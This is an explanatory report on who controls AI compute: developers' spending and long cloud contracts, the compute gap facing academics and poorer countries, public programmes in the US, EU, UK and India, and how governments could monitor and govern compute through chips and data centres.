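The table omits the leading Chinese developers because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American companies so far. Epoch AI still believes that the five companies listed had more compute than anyone else. The ranking may have changed since December 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has grown about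 threefold a year. SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

### Renting from cloud companies

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added SpaceXAI and CoreWeave. Renting spares a developer the cost and delay of building data centres, but suppliers want long commitments. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, some running to 2045. It owes $70.7 billion of that in the year to September 2027, about as much as a year's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate of about $17 billion a quarter.

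Most of the large contracts are hard to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, when it filed to go public. These are five of the largest contracts.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
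| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

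Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceXAI contract is more flexible, but SpaceXAI can also cancel it on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could then lose a large part of its compute to a company that develops competing models.

A developer that orders too little computing capacity may have to buy more later at higher prices. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked. It bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Developers therefore have to forecast demand more than a year ahead, even when their business is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to that quarter.

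Switching chip suppliers takes time because software written for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another. Anthropic has spent years on software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which makes it less dependent on any one supplier. It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases capacity from partners who find the land and power and manage the data centres. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects the programme to account for a growing share of its compute. Anthropic would still depend on Broadcom and Google for many of its chips.

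### How a developer divides its compute

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and another $2 billion or so on inference, according to Epoch AI. The final training runs of the models it released cost only about $500 million.

GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $400 million. The estimate ranges from $130 million with all the lowest values to $1.2 billion with all the highest.

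Anthropic divided its compute similarly in the first half of 2026, although its revenue had grown much faster than its compute costs. It spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. Free access to its models took up the rest. Anthropic pools its chips and can move them between these uses. Customers wanted more than it could supply, so it was giving up sales to do research.

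The price of a final training run is a poor guide to the cost of entering the business. Over about a year, the two Chinese firms that Denain and Wu studied spent $141 million (MiniMax) and $216 million (Z.ai) on research and development compute. Based on the shares Denain and Wu give for final runs, those runs cost about $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. Total spending on research and development compute was about four times the cost of final runs at MiniMax, eight times at Z.ai and ten times at OpenAI.

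Compute is only part of the cost of developing advanced AI. OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, of which about $8 billion was for compute. Much of the rest presumably went to staff and data.

A company that follows others should be able to skip some of the experiments that the leaders had to run. It can read published research, or learn from a competitor's product that something is possible. It can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

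If followers need less compute for experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their compute budgets. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to estimate very roughly. Three companies are too few to show how much compute a follower saves.

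### Does compute decide who can build AI?

The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, and analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A new developer has to compete with these companies for chips, and with OpenAI and Anthropic for the computing capacity that the hyperscalers rent out. Long contracts already cover much of the capacity that will open over the next few years.

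The leading developers could also take a much larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the working total at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and their compute grows a third faster each year than the world's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five, leaving little for anyone else. By then their compute could grow only slightly faster than chip production.

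But at the end of 2025, the leading developers were using only about half of the world's AI compute, or less. The estimates for the five in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were working worldwide, and the five used 38% of them. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were working, and the share is about half, or a little less, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. The remaining chips recommended posts and advertisements, ran models from smaller developers, and did many other jobs. There was enough hardware for several more frontier developers, though a newcomer would have had to buy out its existing users.

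Compute also does not guarantee a leading model. Google owns more compute than any other company, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented and was still trying to catch up. SpaceXAI had enough spare capacity to rent a whole data centre to a competitor. Anthropic did better than Google, Meta and SpaceXAI with a much smaller budget than OpenAI's. These comparisons are rough because Google and Meta had other uses for their chips, but they suggest that a developer needs both a great deal of compute and the skill to use it.

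Developers that follow the leaders further weaken the link between compute and capability. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that capabilities first seen in the best models were likely to become widely available in less than a year. Its evidence came from open models small enough to run on a personal computer, and the lag may have changed since. MiniMax and Z.ai have published most of their models, and their research compute cost about a thirty-fifth and a twenty-third, respectively, of OpenAI's in 2024. This evidence suggests that a large compute budget gives a developer a lead of some months. That lead could still matter a great deal if the newest models bring in most of the revenue or have dangerous abilities that other models don't yet have.

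A smaller firm can also adapt an existing model, which takes very little compute. For example, it could download a model with 400 billion parameters and train it further on 100 million tokens of its own documents. This takes 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, or about 170 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, and costs $250 to $500 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as much compute. A real project costs more, because the firm needs dozens of chips at once to hold the model in memory and will usually need more than one attempt.

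More ambitious adaptations need more compute. Epoch AI assumes that turning base models into OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the base models. Most firms couldn't obtain 30% of the compute used for a large base model.

How much compute a company needs depends on what it wants to do. Building a frontier model takes billions of dollars of compute a year, and only a handful of companies have that much. MiniMax and Z.ai built useful models from scratch for a few hundred million dollars or less, and adapting an existing model can cost less than a laptop. Customers who only want to use a model need no hardware of their own because they pay by the task, and prices have been falling. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. But customers who rent access have no say over what the developer builds next, and the developer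 can change the price or withdraw the model.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

The companies that rent compute to AI developers also invest in them, sell their products and compete with them. Anthropic describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and that both have promised more under certain conditions. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic spends some of Amazon's and Google's investment on compute from them, an arrangement that critics call circular.

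This gives the cloud companies several ways to disadvantage a developer that competes with them. They could keep chips for their own models when demand is high, or promote those models to customers who would otherwise buy Claude. They can also see much of Anthropic's pricing and compute plans. But as investors, they share in its profits, which may make them less eager to compete with it. Anthropic says its ties to them have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

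Most of these concerns come from the section of Anthropic's filing that lists risks to investors. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong there, so the list is not evidence that any cloud company has done these things. Google's behaviour so far suggests otherwise, since it gives about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business and rents some of that to Anthropic, even though its own lab could presumably use more. Anthropic also has enough suppliers to make them compete for its business, at least when its contracts come up for renewal. A small developer with one cloud provider has much less bargaining power.

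The main argument for large suppliers of compute is that scale lowers costs. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies, according to figures Epoch AI takes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Designing their own chips saves much more. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar peak speed. Only a company that needs a very large number of chips can spread out the cost of designing its own, so breaking up the largest buyers might leave everyone more dependent on Nvidia.

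However, lower costs for owners may not lower prices for renters. Cloud companies pass on savings when they have to compete for customers. In 2026 they did not have to, because customers were competing for chips, and by May the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30%.

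## How universities and countries with little compute get access

Universities have far less compute than frontier developers, and most countries have almost none. Researchers in both positions use small machines of their own, share larger ones, rent compute from cloud companies or apply to government-funded programmes.

### What academic researchers can use

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar figure, a median of four GPUs, in papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024.

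Chips have improved since then, but the number of chips per project has grown only modestly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extracted hardware details from 13,921 papers on language processing. The median setup's speed rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the peak speed of four Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

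Four A100s running at 40% of their peak do about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey of authors lasted 123 days, in which these chips could do 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a model with 5 billion parameters on about 180 billion tokens. Training GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take the four chips about 20 years, and training Llama 3.1-405B would take them about 2,400 years.

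GPT-4.5's final training run probably had roughly 30,000 to 80,000 times the computing power used in the median paper. OpenAI's total hardware at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, was more than a million times the hardware used in the median paper. That figure exaggerates the gap because OpenAI divides its chips among many projects and also uses them to serve customers.

The figures from papers are rough. When Hao and colleagues asked authors how many GPUs they had used, 46% gave a higher number than in their paper and 15% gave a lower one. The papers also include work by companies, which tend to have more hardware.

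Access varies between universities too. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, although any American university could apply. Allen and Taufer point out that applying for money and computing time takes staff and spare hours, and smaller universities have less of both.

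### What a class needs

Much teaching about AI needs very little hardware. A free online notebook, such as Google Colab, typically gives a student access to one older GPU with about 16 gigabytes of memory for a few hours. An open-weight model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so students can run it and examine its internal calculations. They can also train a tiny model. Training one with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or about ten minutes on such a GPU. With a few runs of different sizes, students can plot a small scaling curve.

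A class needs only an API to test the most capable models. The API lets the class's own programs send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. Students can check which requests the model refuses, or whether its answers change when they reword a question. They can't inspect the model's parameters, though, and the developer may replace the model halfway through the course.

Studying the internal computations of a large model requires many GPUs. The parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, so a university would need at least ten H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. *NAIRR at 2 years*, a progress report from the US National Science Foundation, describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University that will let researchers across the country do this work on a shared cluster.

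Large safety tests also need a cluster if researchers run the model themselves. For example, a test that gives a 400-billion-parameter model 10,000 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, generates 10 billion tokens. That takes 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 5,600 hours on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed. The actual time would be several times longer because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Pre-training a useful language model takes even more compute.

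A university can have a cluster that its classes cannot use. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that only a few institutions document any access for teaching. Ten of the clusters it examined serve only specific research groups, and twelve normally require a peer-reviewed proposal, which is impractical for a one-term course. Paderborn University and Fulda University of Applied Sciences let classes use decommissioned machines. Old hardware is adequate for learning how to run jobs on a cluster but less suitable for working with current models.

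### How the gap affects research

Academics mostly study questions that their hardware can handle. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, 49% were about inference, 36% about adapting or analysing models after pre-training, and 13% about pre-training. Only the pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest. This is consistent with researchers avoiding pre-training because they can't afford it, but some may find existing models more useful to study.

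Papers that use more computing power are only slightly more influential. Chen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the computing power they could measure, but only 27% to 32% of citations. After they adjusted for topic and other factors, ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

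Neither study can count projects that academics never started because they lacked enough GPUs, or work that companies didn't publish. The evidence shows that academics can do influential research with a few GPUs, but not how much they lose by not having more. They have clearly fallen behind industry in building models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

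### Which countries have AI compute

The gap between countries is also wide. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined where nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies offer AI chips to the public. It counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that those 132 were in only 33 countries. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

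Of the 33 countries, 24 had chips suited to training and the other nine had only chips suited to inference. In earlier work, the same researchers called countries with training hardware the "Compute North", those with only inference hardware the "Compute South", and those with neither the "Compute Desert". People in Compute Desert countries can still rent chips abroad over the internet, but they depend on foreign suppliers and usually have to pay in a foreign currency.

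Counting regions understates the concentration. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, about a fifth, and the European Union had 27. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The census counts a small region the same as a large one, and it leaves out private data centres and smaller local cloud companies.

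### Hosting, owning and controlling

Many governments now want compute sovereignty, meaning access to AI compute that foreign companies or governments cannot easily take away. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate it into the compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the companies that design the chips. A country can do well on one and badly on the others.

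A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre controls only part of what happens to the compute there. If an American cloud company builds a data centre abroad and fills it with Nvidia chips, the host government can tax the site, inspect it and cut off its electricity. But the company decides which customers can use the chips, and can close their accounts remotely. American authorities can demand data that the company stores there, and they decide whether the company may import newer chips.

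A country can own a data centre without fully controlling it. A national investment fund could own the building and every chip in it but pay a foreign company to run the system. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) therefore defines control as the ability to observe the system, make and check decisions about it, and act on those decisions. By this definition, trained staff and usable software matter as much as legal ownership.

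Many data centres have foreign operators. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. These estimates are rough because the data end in 2024, coverage of China is poor, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of total investment value.

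Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries count as sovereign by ownership in the cloud census. Most of those European countries rely on American chips. China is less dependent on them because Huawei designs its own, although Chinese companies also use Nvidia's.

Cloud and chip companies now sell products that address this concern. Amazon plans to spend €7.8 billion on a separate European cloud, and Nvidia was on course to earn $20 billion in a year from governments and countries building their own AI infrastructure, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). An issue brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, examines such products from five American companies and finds that they can give customers more local control but often change how those customers depend on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence.

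### Public compute in the United States

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation started it as a pilot in January 2024 and runs it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors, which supply many of the resources. Applicants request time for a particular project or class. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Projects that used it include a model that identifies agricultural pests and a study of how attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code.

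In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre and will build a single portal for applications, support users and coordinate suppliers. The award cannot pay for new infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*), so NAIRR still depends on machines that others buy. NAIRR publishes no single figure for its capacity. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law.

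NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. States, universities, companies and philanthropists would pool money and equipment to provide the compute, while NSF would pay for coordination, training and course development. Regions with generous donors will probably benefit more than poor ones.

### Europe's AI Factories and gigafactories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries. It oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with training and technical support. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the machines, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. In January 2026, Axner (2026) listed ten AI Factories that were still waiting for new systems, so the number of factories overstates the hardware in use.

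How users apply depends on how much computing time they want. Small firms and start-ups can get a small trial allocation within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most three months, with a decision in four working days. Larger requests go through a competitive evaluation. All three options are free for small AI companies that use them for innovation, while other companies can pay for what they use. Researchers apply through a separate track. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists allocations of 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours (a node is one server, often with four GPUs), awarded after about a month of peer review.

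Fifty thousand GPU-hours over three months is about 23 GPUs running continuously. On H100s at 40% of their peak, that provides 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens. That is a serious research project, although training Llama 3.1-405B took about 500 times as much compute.

The EU wants to add up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium sites, each with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents at first and 75,000 later, and three large ones, each with at least 40,000 at first and 100,000 later. Private consortia will build and run them at a cost of at least €4 billion to €5 billion each. The EU and its member states will buy a share of the computing time in advance for about five years. The EU will pay no more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states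 must at least match its contribution.

The sovereignty rules show how difficult it is to control every layer. A European company or public body must lead each consortium, qualified staff must run critical services from within the EU, and operational data must stay there. But American cloud companies can become major customers and run their part of the capacity with considerable independence. The rules encourage but do not require European chips in the second phase. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies.

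No gigafactory exists yet. Bids for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets. The original plan was to choose winners in early 2027 and open the sites within 18 months. Most of the public money for the second phase depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028.

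### The United Kingdom and India

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. It is free for researchers and start-ups. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government has pledged more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to expand the Cambridge site sixfold with AMD chips. Dawn had supported over 350 projects by then, but that count does not show how many would have gone ahead without Dawn. The first official evaluation came out in November 2026 and covers only the set-up and early operation.

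India subsidises compute supplied by private companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, selected cloud companies offer GPU time and the state pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible researchers, start-ups and public bodies. In late 2025 the government put the pool at about 38,000 GPUs, with an average price of under a dollar an hour. The companies own the chips, so India needs less money upfront, but it has to keep paying to keep prices low.

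### Sharing machines without a national programme

Universities can also pool their own resources. Eight universities in the north of England shared a machine called Bede. When its funding ended in July 2026, six of them agreed to keep it running for another year, and outside users lost their allocation. Each of the six now gets a sixth of the resources, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026).

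*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyses this kind of sharing using the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Shared resources tend to last when it is clear who may use them, when benefits roughly match contributions, and when users help set the rules and can see whether others follow them. This approach suits compute because an hour of computing time that one group uses is unavailable to everyone else. Bede has clear members and fixed shares, but these rules don't increase the supply of the chips most in demand. Its newest GPUs are oversubscribed, while its old V100s have spare capacity.

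### Are the public programmes large enough?

The next table compares several public resources with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025.

| Public resource | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory machine | About 24,000 | 1.4% |
| UK AIRR, target for 2030 | 106,000–212,000 | 6–12% |
| Seven gigafactories, first-phase minimum | 220,000 | 13% |
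| Seven gigafactories, second-phase minimum | 600,000 | 34% |

The British range is converted from the target of 420 exaflops (4.2 × 10^20 operations per second) reported in Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection*. The upper figure uses the H100's ordinary 8-bit peak. The lower figure uses a peak twice as high, which suppliers often quote and which assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero.

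The table makes the public programmes look larger than they are, because OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 alone and most of the public capacity won't exist for years. The public would also get only part of the gigafactories' capacity. If the EU paid 17% of the equipment cost, member states together paid another 17%, and they received capacity in proportion, they would have about 200,000 of the 600,000 H100-equivalents.

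That is too little to compete with OpenAI, but it would equal the hardware used for about 160,000 median research papers. Whether a programme is too small depends on its purpose. A few thousand chips can make a large difference to academics who now have four chips each. A government that wants a national frontier developer needs far more, and would have to give most of the capacity to one team instead of dividing it among hundreds.

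*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries can pool a limited amount of compute as a fallback, so that they could leave a foreign supplier if they had to. A rough calculation supports the idea for basic services. If 25,000 H100s averaged 10% of their peak while running a 400-billion-parameter model, they could produce about 540 million answers of 500 tokens a day. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, they could produce only 27 million a day. The countries would also need a good model that they were free to run.

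### Obsolescence and who benefits

Public machines age quickly. A gigafactory that opened in late 2028 with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have about 3% of the capacity that Epoch AI expects at the largest American sites. On Bede, V100s already sit idle because researchers prefer to queue for newer chips. Governments can reduce the problem by buying computing time instead of hardware, as the EU plans to do with gigafactories, or by budgeting for upgrades from the start. The gigafactory tender favours bids with the latest chips and uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement. Older machines can still serve classes and scientific work that doesn't need the newest designs.

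Critics also see public compute as a subsidy to chip makers. Hardware is most of the cost of a large site and Nvidia's margins are high, so much of the public money can become Nvidia's profit. Nvidia has encouraged the spending. Its chief executive has said that "Every country needs sovereign AI", according to Tech Policy Press, which describes the industry's offer as "sovereignty as a service".

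Governments can send less public money to Nvidia by buying from other chip designers, as Britain did with AMD, and a large public order could give a new European chip its first customer. But a university that rents Nvidia GPUs from a cloud company pays for both companies' profits. The objection that public money goes to Nvidia is therefore a stronger argument for buying less compute than for renting it. A government could spend some of the money on researchers, data or software instead, which might achieve more than extra chips for many academic projects.

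## Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

A government that hands out computing time already influences who can build AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could do much more with compute, including monitoring what developers build and stopping some of it, because chips are easier to control than data or algorithms.

Data, code and model weights (a model's parameters) are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer them in a little over two hours. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and while one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

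### Four properties and three uses

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and look up their speed. And its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies such as TSMC and ASML controlling essential steps. They also rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on these properties.

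| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements. The paper also compares chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades with inspections, serial numbers and export controls. Each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because enriched uranium has few uses and a capable model has many.

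Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building what. A government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or keep a register of advanced chips and their owners. The second is allocation, which means changing who gets compute. Public programmes like NAIRR do this, and a government could also direct compute toward defensive research, or buy a large reserve and release it to speed up or slow down AI progress.

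Enforcement means making developers follow rules. Cloud companies could refuse large jobs to customers who have not had their models audited. More speculatively, manufacturers could build chips that connect at high speed to only a limited number of other chips, or that start a very large training run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically. Locks on nuclear weapons work on a similar principle.

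Some of these ideas are already in use and others need basic research. The 19 authors disagree about which would be desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, acknowledges that readers may suspect a bias toward AI developers and calls this suspicion healthy.

### What outsiders can detect

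Epoch AI's database is a good test of how easily data centres can be detected, because it relies mostly on public sources. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. They then study each site using permits, company documents and satellite images. In the images they look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse can be as large as a data centre but seldom has all three.

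The cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed almost exactly the same figure. But when the researchers mistook one type of cooling unit for another at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, which was impossible for its size. The method does not work on Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

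Images can show whether a company's statements are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that its builder had promised to open by the third quarter of 2025. An image from that August showed that part of the main building was still bare foundation. Photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15. It began removing the extra ones after residents complained.

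The method also works in China, where companies disclose less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. It cites moving cooling fans, water vapour rising from the towers and cars parked outside as evidence that buildings there were running. It puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure depends on an estimate of which Huawei chips are inside, because satellite images don't show them.

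A satellite image does not show the chips or racks, who is renting them, or what they are computing. Clouds can block the view, and recent high-resolution images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find data centres in images without already knowing roughly where to look.

Much of the other 56% of the world's compute is probably in smaller sites that Epoch AI has not examined, so it was not necessarily hidden. But a smaller site can still be large enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Spread over 100 days, such a run needs about 29,000 H100-equivalents at 40% of their peak speed, which takes about 25 MW of IT power with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Public images are therefore useful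 for finding the largest clusters, but they cannot reliably show that nobody is secretly doing a run of 10^26 FLOP. Governments can do better than Epoch AI because they can also use electricity records, customs data and their intelligence agencies.

### Who can cut off access

A cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes. But excludability gives control to whoever holds the chips, and a government has that control only if it can give orders to the holder. Smuggled chips are the clearest case where it can't. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 was 300,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, they could do 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, but they are probably split among many buyers.

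Barnett points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters even if their share of the world total is small, because a developer needs only enough for one large training run. He expects governments to find it much easier to track new chips, which come from a handful of factories, than chips already sold.

### Counting chips does not show what they compute

Counting the H100s in a building would give an inspector an upper limit on the work the chips could do. Running at 40% of their peak for 29 days, 100,000 H100s could train one model with 10^26 FLOP, or ten models with 10^25 FLOP each. With the same number of operations, a 400-billion-parameter model could answer 250 billion short questions, though this would take longer because inference uses chips less efficiently. The chips could also run climate simulations, and only some of these uses would concern a regulator.

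High electricity use does not prove that a computing facility is training AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate models, molecular simulations and financial modelling can also draw high power for long periods, and found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms. Combining power readings with other signals, such as network traffic and chip activity, works better. Software trained on this combined data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work.

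Training and inference also differ in their network traffic. Heim and colleagues explain that a cluster serving customers needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site. Reinforcement learning makes this difference less useful, because the text a model generates during such training doesn't have to leave the building.

Regulators depend on developers to report how much compute they used for a model. Ansari reviewed the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical way to check these reports in any of them.

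### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Sastry and colleagues concede that compute governance becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability level. Researchers often measure how quickly this need falls by choosing a capability level and tracking the least training compute that any model has used to reach it over time.

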